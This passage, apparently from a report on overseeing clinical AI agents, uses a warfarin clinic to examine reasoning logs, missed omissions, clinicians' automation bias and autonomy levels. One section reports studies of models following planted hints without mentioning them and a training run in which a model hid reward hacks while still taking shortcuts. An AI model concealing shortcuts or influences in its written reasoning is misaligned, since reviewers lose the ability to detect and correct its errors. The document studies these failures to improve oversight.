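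In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which of a model's stated reasoning steps affect its answer. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 exam questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each tied to a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. For each question, they calculated the share of steps whose removal changed the answer. The average share was about 10 per cent for all three models.

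This is less damning than it sounds, because if two findings each point to the same diagnosis, removing either one changes nothing, even if the model used both. The team acknowledges that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence. It also reports that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and takes this as a likely sign of after-the-fact justification. But the models originally got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, so the correction rate is based on very few questions. Across all 100, accuracy fell slightly when passages were removed.

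In another experiment, whose results are harder to dismiss, the team added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74 per cent of the time, Claude 80 per cent and Gemini 85 per cent, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51 per cent of cases, but followed it about as often as the others.

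Some cues had little effect. When the researchers showed the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1 or 2 per cent of the test questions. Newer models have since replaced all three, and exam questions with a planted hint are much simpler than charts. But charts contain many hints of their own, such as the diagnosis suggested in a referral letter or a plan copied forward from an old note. In the warfarin clinic, a note from last year reading "usually cut by a tenth when high" might determine the agent's dose, while the written reasoning mentions only the INR and the stable doses. The log would show that the agent had read the note, but not how much it influenced the dose.

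### When training changes what the model writes

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61 per cent, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

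Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further details. Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while writing about them less. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run and not part of any production model, but a model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and the second may be easier to learn.

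A vendor could make the same mistake with a clinical agent. Reviewers might object to reasoning such as "I will skip the interaction check to save time", and the vendor might train the agent until such sentences disappear. The log would then look better, but the agent might still be skipping the check.

The hospital may not get the full reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, specifies that each reasoning step from its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models always includes an encrypted signature and may include a summary. A hospital that builds on these models may therefore store a string it can't read and a summary of text that nobody at the hospital has seen. Some reasoning may never become text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a September report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work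 outside the usual sequence of written steps.

Written reasoning is still worth storing because it gives reviewers leads. If the text mentions last year's note, the reviewer knows to look at that note. The reviewer can also compare a factual statement such as "no interacting drugs" with the tool call behind it, and will find in line 6 that the agent checked only one hospital's list. But if the text doesn't mention a piece of evidence, the reviewer can't conclude that the evidence had no influence. To test that, someone has to remove or change the evidence and run the case again, as Bao and colleagues did with Decision2Care's imaging reports.

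### Actions that nobody took

The agent in the warfarin session never asked whether the patient had started any new medicines, and nothing in the log shows where it should have. The usable log does record one omission, that Reyes did not open the medication list (line 9), but only because its designers had decided in advance to track whether the list was opened.

A log can also be missing whole sessions. For example, a patient who skips the blood test that would trigger a session won't appear in the log, but may be in more danger than anyone who does.

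*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) offers the best evidence so far on how much omissions matter. Its procedure, ClinTraj, audits trajectories, the ordered series of decisions an AI system makes on one case as evidence arrives. The study used 300 cases drawn from cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, cardiology admissions in the US database MIMIC-IV, and teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT.

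The researchers split each case into checkpoints, usually one for each day that brought new results. At each checkpoint, the AI system received only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, not the clinicians' assessments or plans. It had to give a working diagnosis and recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. If the timing of a result was unclear, the researchers released it on the latest plausible day so that the system would not see it too early.

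Physicians wrote a guide for each disease that listed which tests and treatments were needed, when they were needed, and what could happen if they were left out. Raters used it to score each decision's potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and counted a decision as potentially unsafe if it scored 2 or more. They separately scored whether the decision was clinically acceptable. An omission counted as an error only if the action was due at that checkpoint or the system had explicitly declined it, so the same missing test did not count as a new error every day. An AI judge scored all the trajectories. For a sample of 300, three people with clinical backgrounds independently scored every decision, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The published rates are based on these human scores, weighted to represent all the trajectories.

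The researchers then counted how many of the trajectories that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one bad decision.

| Source | Cases | Checkpoints per case | AI systems | Passed through a potentially unsafe decision (95% interval) | Passed through a clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 96 | 4.8 | 7 | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 96 | 5.8 | 4 | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% |
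| ASCENT | 108 | 2.7 | 4 | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% |

A longer case gives a system more chances to make an unsafe decision, which may explain part of the difference between the sources. The sources also tested different systems. Data rules did not allow the strongest models to be used on MIMIC-IV, so its 76.2 per cent comes from smaller models that the researchers could run on their own servers. But strong models also made potentially unsafe decisions. On the hospital cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis 91.6 per cent of the time, and 35.2 per cent of those successes included such a decision.

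In the hospital cases, the most common failure was omitting a time-critical action, at 42.0 per cent. Premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) was second, at 15.0 per cent. The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose from 23 per cent at admission to 29 per cent at the last checkpoint before discharge, when a wrong decision could send a patient home too soon.

These are ratings of potential harm. No patient received care based on the systems' decisions, and in real care a clinician might have supplied the missing action. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as harmful. In a pilot, ten raters judged whether the same 50 errors carried moderate or severe potential harm, and their agreement was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages therefore depend on the raters' standard, though raters would need a very different standard to find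 no unsafe decisions.

Suppose a hospital logs only the agent's final diagnosis and whether it proved correct. If the agent failed to recommend an antiplatelet drug (which helps prevent clots) on the first day but named the right heart disease at discharge, the case would count as a success. If the hospital logs every intermediate decision, a reviewer can see what the agent recommended on the first day, but will notice that the drug is missing only if they know it was due.

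The warfarin clinic therefore needs a written standard alongside its log. One rule might require staff to ask about new medicines the same day a patient with months of stable results has an unexplained INR above 3.5. The clinic can then search for sessions with such a result and no recorded question. A second rule could set the latest date for each patient's next test. Comparing those dates with the results received each day would find the patients who never triggered a session. Both checks will produce some false alarms, because staff may have asked by phone without noting it, or the patient may have been tested elsewhere.

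### Questions about one dose change

The table applies these limits to the session with the INR of 3.6, assuming the usable log.

| Question | Can a reviewer answer it from the log? | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which medication list did the agent read, and when? | Yes | Nothing |
| Did the order match the agent's proposal? | Yes | Nothing |
| Which other patients' proposals carried the same misleading screen text? | Yes | The logs of the other sessions |
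| Did the pharmacist read the proposal? | In part, from the time it was open and the items the pharmacist opened | Observation, or the pharmacist's own account |
| Did the pharmacist know that the list covered only one hospital? | No | An interview or a test |
| Did anyone phone the patient? | In part, if the phone system is logged or someone made a note | Phone records, or the patient's account |
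| Did the patient take the new dose? | No | The patient's account |
| Why did the agent prefer 4.5 mg? | In part, from the option probabilities and any written reasoning | Repeat runs with evidence removed or changed |
| Did the agent leave out something it should have done? | In part, from the list of what it did | A written standard of what was due |
| Which patients should have had a session but did not? | No | A list of the blood tests due |
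| Would the pharmacist have chosen the same dose without the agent? | No | Doses that pharmacists wrote down before seeing the agent's, or a comparison group |

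## How well clinicians catch errors in AI advice

A session log can show that a pharmacist accepted a dose, but not whether the pharmacist would have noticed a wrong one. Researchers test this by giving clinicians advice that contains known errors and counting how many they miss.

### Experiments with planted errors

A well-known 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias in medicine, though without a language model. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80 per cent of the images with correct suggestions, but only 20 per cent of those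 with wrong ones. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats results from simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal of harm that needs confirmation. The review also includes evidence that readers' accuracy fell when the AI missed a cancer, so an AI system can mislead by flagging nothing as well as by flagging the wrong thing.

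In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would catch errors in its advice. The 44 participants, who took part in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. The recommendations were free of errors for 22 physicians, while for the other 22 the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70 per cent of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

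Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored it on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence it gave for and against them, and the next steps it proposed. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

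The average probably understates the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the wrong advice lowered performance by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Wrong AI recommendations pushed participants' accuracy well below what they achieved unaided. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check. In the warfarin clinic, checking for the missing antibiotic takes a phone call to the patient, which is much harder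 than reading a number on the screen.

### Errors in drafted messages

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025) reports the experiment closest to an agent's daily work. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies to edit and send. Four drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a mistake in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

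In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and each error was missed by at least 13 of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use. A hospital that surveyed these physicians about the tool would not have learned that they were missing most of the errors.

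Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent each erroneous draft without edits. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit recorded in a log can therefore look like careful review even when the reviewer missed the error. If a pharmacist moves the next warfarin test from a Tuesday to a Wednesday but misses the interaction, the log will still show that the pharmacist changed the proposal.

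The simulation had no comparison group of physicians who wrote replies from scratch. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft, so the two-thirds figure measures the share of errors left uncorrected after review rather than the share the AI caused.

### When a clinician agrees with wrong advice

A clinician whose answer matches the AI's wrong answer may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a good way to check. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In randomly chosen consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the rest, it ran out of the physician's sight,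 so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

The physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations when they could see the assistant, and in 62.3 per cent when they couldn't. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if they couldn't. The suggestion can therefore account for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

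The 38.8 per cent is also discouraging, because it means that hard cases tend to mislead people and AI systems in the same direction. Physicians who would have made the same mistake on their own are unlikely to catch it in the AI's advice, even if they think independently.

### Whether explanations help

Vendors often offer explanations as the remedy, arguing that a clinician can spot a faulty step if the AI shows its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 US radiologists averaging 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses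 with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. The results for wrong diagnoses give that conclusion little support:

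| What the radiologists saw | Cases in which the AI's first diagnosis was wrong | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct |
| List of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 63.3% or 80.0%, depending on whether the explanation was correct |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30.4% |

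The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step (16 cases instead of 15). The reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where AI support made the most difference, and that another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model was correct, still favoured the reasoning. The figures for wrong diagnoses rest on four to seven cases per format, too few to establish whether the reasoning changes how often radiologists follow wrong advice.

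The list of five did worst, which is surprising because doctors learn to make such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. A list may look as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease on their own. They then saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, followed by its reasoning, and could revise their diagnosis after each step. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the model's suggestions did not include the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve and some did worse than they had alone, so seeing the reasoning evidently did not protect them reliably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also concludes that explanations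 in general do not reliably protect against wrong recommendations, and adds that they can sometimes increase trust in them.

A reviewer convinced by a fluent argument may feel less need to check the facts behind it. An explanation is more useful if it shows where to check. For example, a note such as "No interacting drugs on this hospital's list, last updated in March" gives the pharmacist a reason to phone the patient and ask about any newer drugs, which a paragraph on how warfarin is metabolised doesn't.

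### Live care at Penda Health

The fullest evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a private company whose clinics around Nairobi supplied the 1,469 records mentioned earlier. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, comments on their notes as they work, but the clinical officers make the final decision.

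The first version, which gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, produced the 115 harmful recommendations that physicians counted in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Clinicians adopted 25 of these fully, 42 partly and 48 not at all. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

The clinicians also ignored much good advice. The reviewers found safety concerns, such as an inappropriate drug or an overlooked diagnosis, in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes. In 420 encounters, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan, and in 362 of those the tool had given helpful advice. The tool reduced an existing risk in 118 encounters. According to the paper's results, the risk was fully mitigated in 67 of these and partly mitigated in 51, although the abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated.

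Clinicians thus followed 58 per cent of the harmful recommendations and, by the paper's count, 22 per cent of the beneficial ones. When the researchers re-examined the recommendations that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. Clinicians could follow such advice by leaving the note unchanged, whereas following good advice usually meant changing it, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show that they preferred bad advice. The figures also depended on reviewers' judgement, since a single reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

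If inertia explains much of the gap, it may also lead clinicians to leave an agent's errors in place. At Penda, the clinician wrote the plan and the AI commented on it, so a clinician who did nothing kept their own plan. In the warfarin clinic, the agent writes the plan, and it stands, with any errors, unless the clinician changes it.

Some of the clinicians' indifference was reasonable. The tool sometimes recommended tests the clinics did not offer or drugs they did not stock. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In a parallel study, clinicians said such responses had made them lose confidence in the tool.

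Penda then rebuilt AI Consult to check every visit automatically. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. The software still ran for the clinicians without it but hid its alerts, so the researchers could see which visits would have ended with a red alert unresolved.

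At first, clinicians with and without the tool both left 35 to 40 per cent of visits "in red". Penda then made the software faster, had experienced users coach their colleagues, and showed each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest. In the main study period, independent physicians found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6 and 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the physicians who rated the visits did not know which group each visit came from.

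These gains have not yet produced a clear benefit for patients. The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned their 103 clinical officers to work with or without the same version of the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant.

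Experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians might also have acted on the advice too rarely for it to make much difference.

There is little evidence on the same question from live care outside Penda. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. They did barely better than chance, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments but does not show whether they would have caught an error in one.

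### Why counting acceptances does not measure oversight

Penda's trial also shows how little an acceptance rate reveals about whether clinicians catch errors. The expert panel rated 918 of the 1,000 red-alert outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2 per cent) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice at least partly about three-quarters of the time. That seems reasonable given how good most of the advice was, but the overall rate doesn't show how often they followed the unsafe or inappropriate advice.

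But the panel judged the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice to be justified in only 284 encounters, or 28.4 per cent. Most of the other 716 decisions must have involved good advice, because only 82 outputs were neutral or worse. Clinicians disregarded the advice entirely in only 232 encounters, so they must have followed it fully or in part in at least 484 of the 716. The most likely explanation is that they often acted on one part of a good recommendation and left out another, such as stopping an unnecessary antibiotic but not ordering the recommended test.

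The panel may have misjudged some cases. Experts who read a record afterwards don't know what the patient said or could afford, so they may think a decision was unjustified when it made sense at the time. In Korom and colleagues' study, pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, the panel would have to be wrong in a very large number of cases for 28 per cent to be reassuring.

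Reviewers can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and a count of acceptances does not distinguish between the two. Suppose 6 of 120 warfarin proposals are wrong. One pharmacist rejects those six, while another rejects six correct proposals and accepts all the wrong ones. Both accept 95 per cent of the proposals. A manager who compares these rates will think the pharmacists are equally good, although the second let every error through and also disrupted six patients' treatment.

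Setting a target for the rate makes this worse. Penda coached clinicians based on how many alerts they left unresolved, which worked because most of the alerts were sound. But independent physicians found no clinically meaningful treatment error in about 32 per cent of the visits that ended with a red treatment alert, and found one in about 34 per cent of the visits that ended with a green mark. A clinician under pressure to clear every alert might change a sound plan, and would get no prompt to reconsider many plans that contained errors. A hospital can tell whether clinicians were right to reject advice only if someone judges the advice itself.

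### Simulations, rare errors and older models

The experiments differ from live care in how often the AI was wrong:

| Study | Setting | AI | How often the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated mammogram reading | Suggestions presented as an AI's | 12 of 40 images |
| Qazi and colleagues | Written cases | GPT-4o | 3 of 6 cases |
| Biro and colleagues | Simulated patient messages | AI-generated drafts | 4 of 18 drafts |
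| Spitzer and colleagues | Written cases with scans | GPT-4 | 4 to 7 of 20 cases |
| *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* | Live care | GPT-4o, 2024 | 115 of 1,469 outputs harmful |
| *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* | Live care | GPT-4o, May 2025 | 42 of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate |

People tend to become less watchful when a machine is usually right. Biro and colleagues suspected that this happened in their simulation, even though more than a fifth of the drafts had errors. A pharmacist who sees one wrong dose in fifty may catch a smaller share of the errors than the physicians in that simulation did. The warfarin pharmacist also has at most four minutes for each case, while participants in Qazi and colleagues' trial had more than twelve.

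Other differences could have the opposite effect, making participants catch fewer errors in a simulation than they would in practice. Missing a simulated error harms nobody, so participants may take less care than they would with a patient they know. They also can't phone the patient to check a doubtful fact. I would be surprised if the two sets of differences cancelled out exactly, but the studies don't show which has the larger effect.

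All the language models named in these studies are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on cases like these, but clinicians won't necessarily catch more of the remaining mistakes, which may be rarer and more plausible. The studies also tested advice and drafts, not agents that carry out a plan over several steps.

Reviewers' skills may also decline as they use AI. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before AI assistance became routine and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a clinic's pharmacists could become worse at recognising a bad warfarin dose after some years of rarely having to work out doses themselves.

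### Whether review can make a strong system less accurate

Some people go further and conclude from this evidence that human review may do harm. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems. This contradicts what the article calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

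The argument is easier to assess with a little arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of the agent's proposals that are right, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer puts right, and *r* the share of right proposals that the reviewer spoils. The share that is right after review is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review therefore improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ar*, that is, if the reviewer fixes more proposals than they spoil. Suppose the warfarin agent is right 95 per cent of the time, so that 114 of the day's 120 proposals are right and 6 are wrong. If the pharmacist corrects a third of the errors, about the rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation, they fix two. If they also spoil three of the 114 good proposals, patients get fewer correct doses than they would have without review. If the agent improves to 99 per cent, it makes six errors in a five-day week. At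 the same correction rate, the pharmacist again fixes two, so review improves accuracy only if they spoil no more than one of the week's 594 good proposals.

This argument is serious and gets stronger as agents improve, but counting right and wrong proposals treats all errors as equal. If a pharmacist brings forward three blood tests unnecessarily and catches one dangerous interaction, accuracy goes down. Most hospitals would still accept three patients making an extra trip if one other patient may have avoided a serious bleed.

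*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* notes that the tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used an advanced generative AI system. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided which facts matter. The physician and the model get the same text, so the physician has no information that the model lacks. In a clinic, the physician can notice that the patient is confused, press on the abdomen or ask who manages the pills at home.

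Clinicians can draw out a patient's circumstances and preferences, but how much this adds to accuracy is still unclear. Sánchez lists it as a hypothesis that no study in the review tested directly. AI systems can also ask patients questions, and they will get better at it.

Another reason to keep a clinician involved is that a harmed patient needs someone who can answer for the decision. But making someone responsible doesn't show that they will catch errors. If accountability is a hospital's only reason for involving a clinician, it may end up with a pharmacist who is accountable for 120 doses a day but able to improve very few of them.

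The case for review is therefore stronger when the reviewer can find out something the agent could not than when the reviewer only rereads what the agent read. For the patient with an INR of 3.6, asking the patient would have revealed the antibiotic, but rereading the medication list would not have.

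## Deciding which actions need approval and designing the approval

If a hospital makes a pharmacist approve everything an agent does, the pharmacist will spend most of that time on actions where review finds no error. The hospital has to choose which actions should wait for a person's approval, and design the approval step so that the person has a real chance of finding an error.

### Five levels of autonomy

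In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale. The examples in the last column apply it to the warfarin clinic.

| Level | Name | What it could mean for a warfarin dose |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The agent displays past INRs and doses |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The agent suggests a dose, and the pharmacist writes the order |
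| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The agent prepares the order, and the pharmacist releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The agent places the order itself, within limits the clinic has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The agent manages doses and tests over months and adapts as results come in |

A level applies to one action in one task within a particular hospital workflow. It depends mainly on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises each case. The same agent can therefore be at A0 when it displays results and at A3 when it books tests, so a vendor who describes a whole product as "A2" gives the hospital very little information.

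Liu and Liu emphasise two boundaries. One is the step from A1 to A2, which they call the action-enablement boundary because the agent now prepares something that a computer can execute. At A1, a pharmacist who agrees with a suggested dose still has to open the order screen and type it in. At A2, the order already exists, and the pharmacist can release it in a moment of inattention. Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation of the particular case before release, which a single click on a batch of thirty orders would not provide.

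The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. From A3 onwards, the agent acts without anyone authorising each case at the time. For example, a committee that approved a dosing protocol in March has authorised a type of action, but nobody has reviewed whether that action is right for the patient being treated today.

The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu want independent tests of whether different people would assign the same level to the same action. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so an action can stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

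A higher level doesn't always mean a higher risk. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the same point about its own, similar scale. An A0 summary that leaves out a new antibiotic can lead a pharmacist to a dangerous dose, while an A3 reminder about Thursday's blood test is unlikely to hurt anyone. The hospital has to judge the risk before it chooses the level.

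### What should decide the level

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding which actions need approval. The hospital divides the workflow into small tasks, gives each a provisional tier, tightens the tier where an error would be especially harmful or hard to correct, and then decides who may act and who must supervise. The paper's criteria overlap, but four questions cover most of what the warfarin clinic needs to ask.

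Whether an action needs approval depends partly on how much harm it could cause if it is wrong. A wrong dose can cause a bleed or a stroke, while a wrong appointment time usually causes annoyance.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and on how hard its effects are to reverse in practice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that reversibility does not depend on who authorised the action. For example, a pharmacist's approval doesn't make a message easier to recall once the patient has read it.

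A series of steps can be dangerous even if each one is reversible. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, also by Liu and Liu (2026), gives the example of a patient on warfarin who is travelling when a test is due. Under an approved protocol, the agent moves the test, continues the dose, tells the patient that the last INR was in range and closes the task. Each of these steps can be reversed, but closing the task may have removed the only reminder, so nobody would notice if the patient missed the test.

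Whether an action needs approval depends partly on how soon it could cause harm compared with how soon someone would notice the mistake. Warfarin acts over days, so a pharmacist who spots a wrong order the next morning can usually still phone the patient. A wrong insulin dose can do harm within hours.

Hospitals should ask whether the reviewer can check the agent's answer independently. They may be most tempted to skip this question, because an approval step looks the same on a flow chart either way. When an action is dangerous and the reviewer has no independent way to check it, the hospital should either provide one, such as time to phone the patient, or keep the action at A0 or A1 and have the pharmacist work out the dose.

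The table applies these questions to five of the warfarin agent's actions.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversal and time to harm | Independent check | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display six months of INRs and doses | Can mislead whoever sets the dose | Easy to correct; harm comes only through a later decision | Yes, in the laboratory and prescribing records | A0 |
| Suggest causes of an unexpected INR and questions for the patient | Pharmacist may overlook another cause | Easy to correct; harm comes only through a later decision | Yes, by asking the patient | A1 |
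| Prepare an order for a new dose | Bleed or clot | Pharmacist can cancel the order, but not tablets already taken; days | Partly from the chart; new medicines only by asking | A2 |
| Tell the patient the new dose | Bleed or clot | Patient may act on it the same evening; days | Yes, by comparing it with the order | A2 |
| Move a routine test by up to a week | Usually inconvenience, sometimes a missed test | Easy to rebook; weeks | Yes, in the appointment system | A3, with conditions |

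For a patient at home, the agent's message is in effect the prescription, so the pharmacist should see its full text and release it together with the order. This applies even though a hospital might class the message as clerical work and let the agent send it alone.

None of the five actions is at A4. An agent that set both doses and test dates for months would control when the clinic received the results that could reveal its mistakes.

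The hospital can also require approval of an action for some patients and not others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting an AI system act alone on a subset of cases while it only supports clinicians on the rest. In the warfarin clinic, the obvious candidates are proposals to continue the same dose when the INR is in range. But the same dose may not be safe for a patient whose INR was 2.5 this morning if they started an antibiotic last night. The clinic could have the agent first ask each patient about new medicines and symptoms, and let it continue the dose without approval only if the patient reports no changes.

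### Writing down the permission

Professional rules define what a pharmacist or nurse may do, and Liu and Liu adapt the idea to software. Their automation scope of practice is a record of what an agent may do and under which conditions. An invented entry for the warfarin clinic might read:

- Action: move a routine INR test. Level: A3.
- Conditions: the last four INRs were in range, the dose has not changed for three months, and the patient has reported no bleeding and no new medicines in the past two days.
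- Limit: one move per test, by no more than seven days.
- Follow-up: the test stays on the list of tests due, under a named pharmacist, until a result for this patient arrives.
- If any condition fails: A2.

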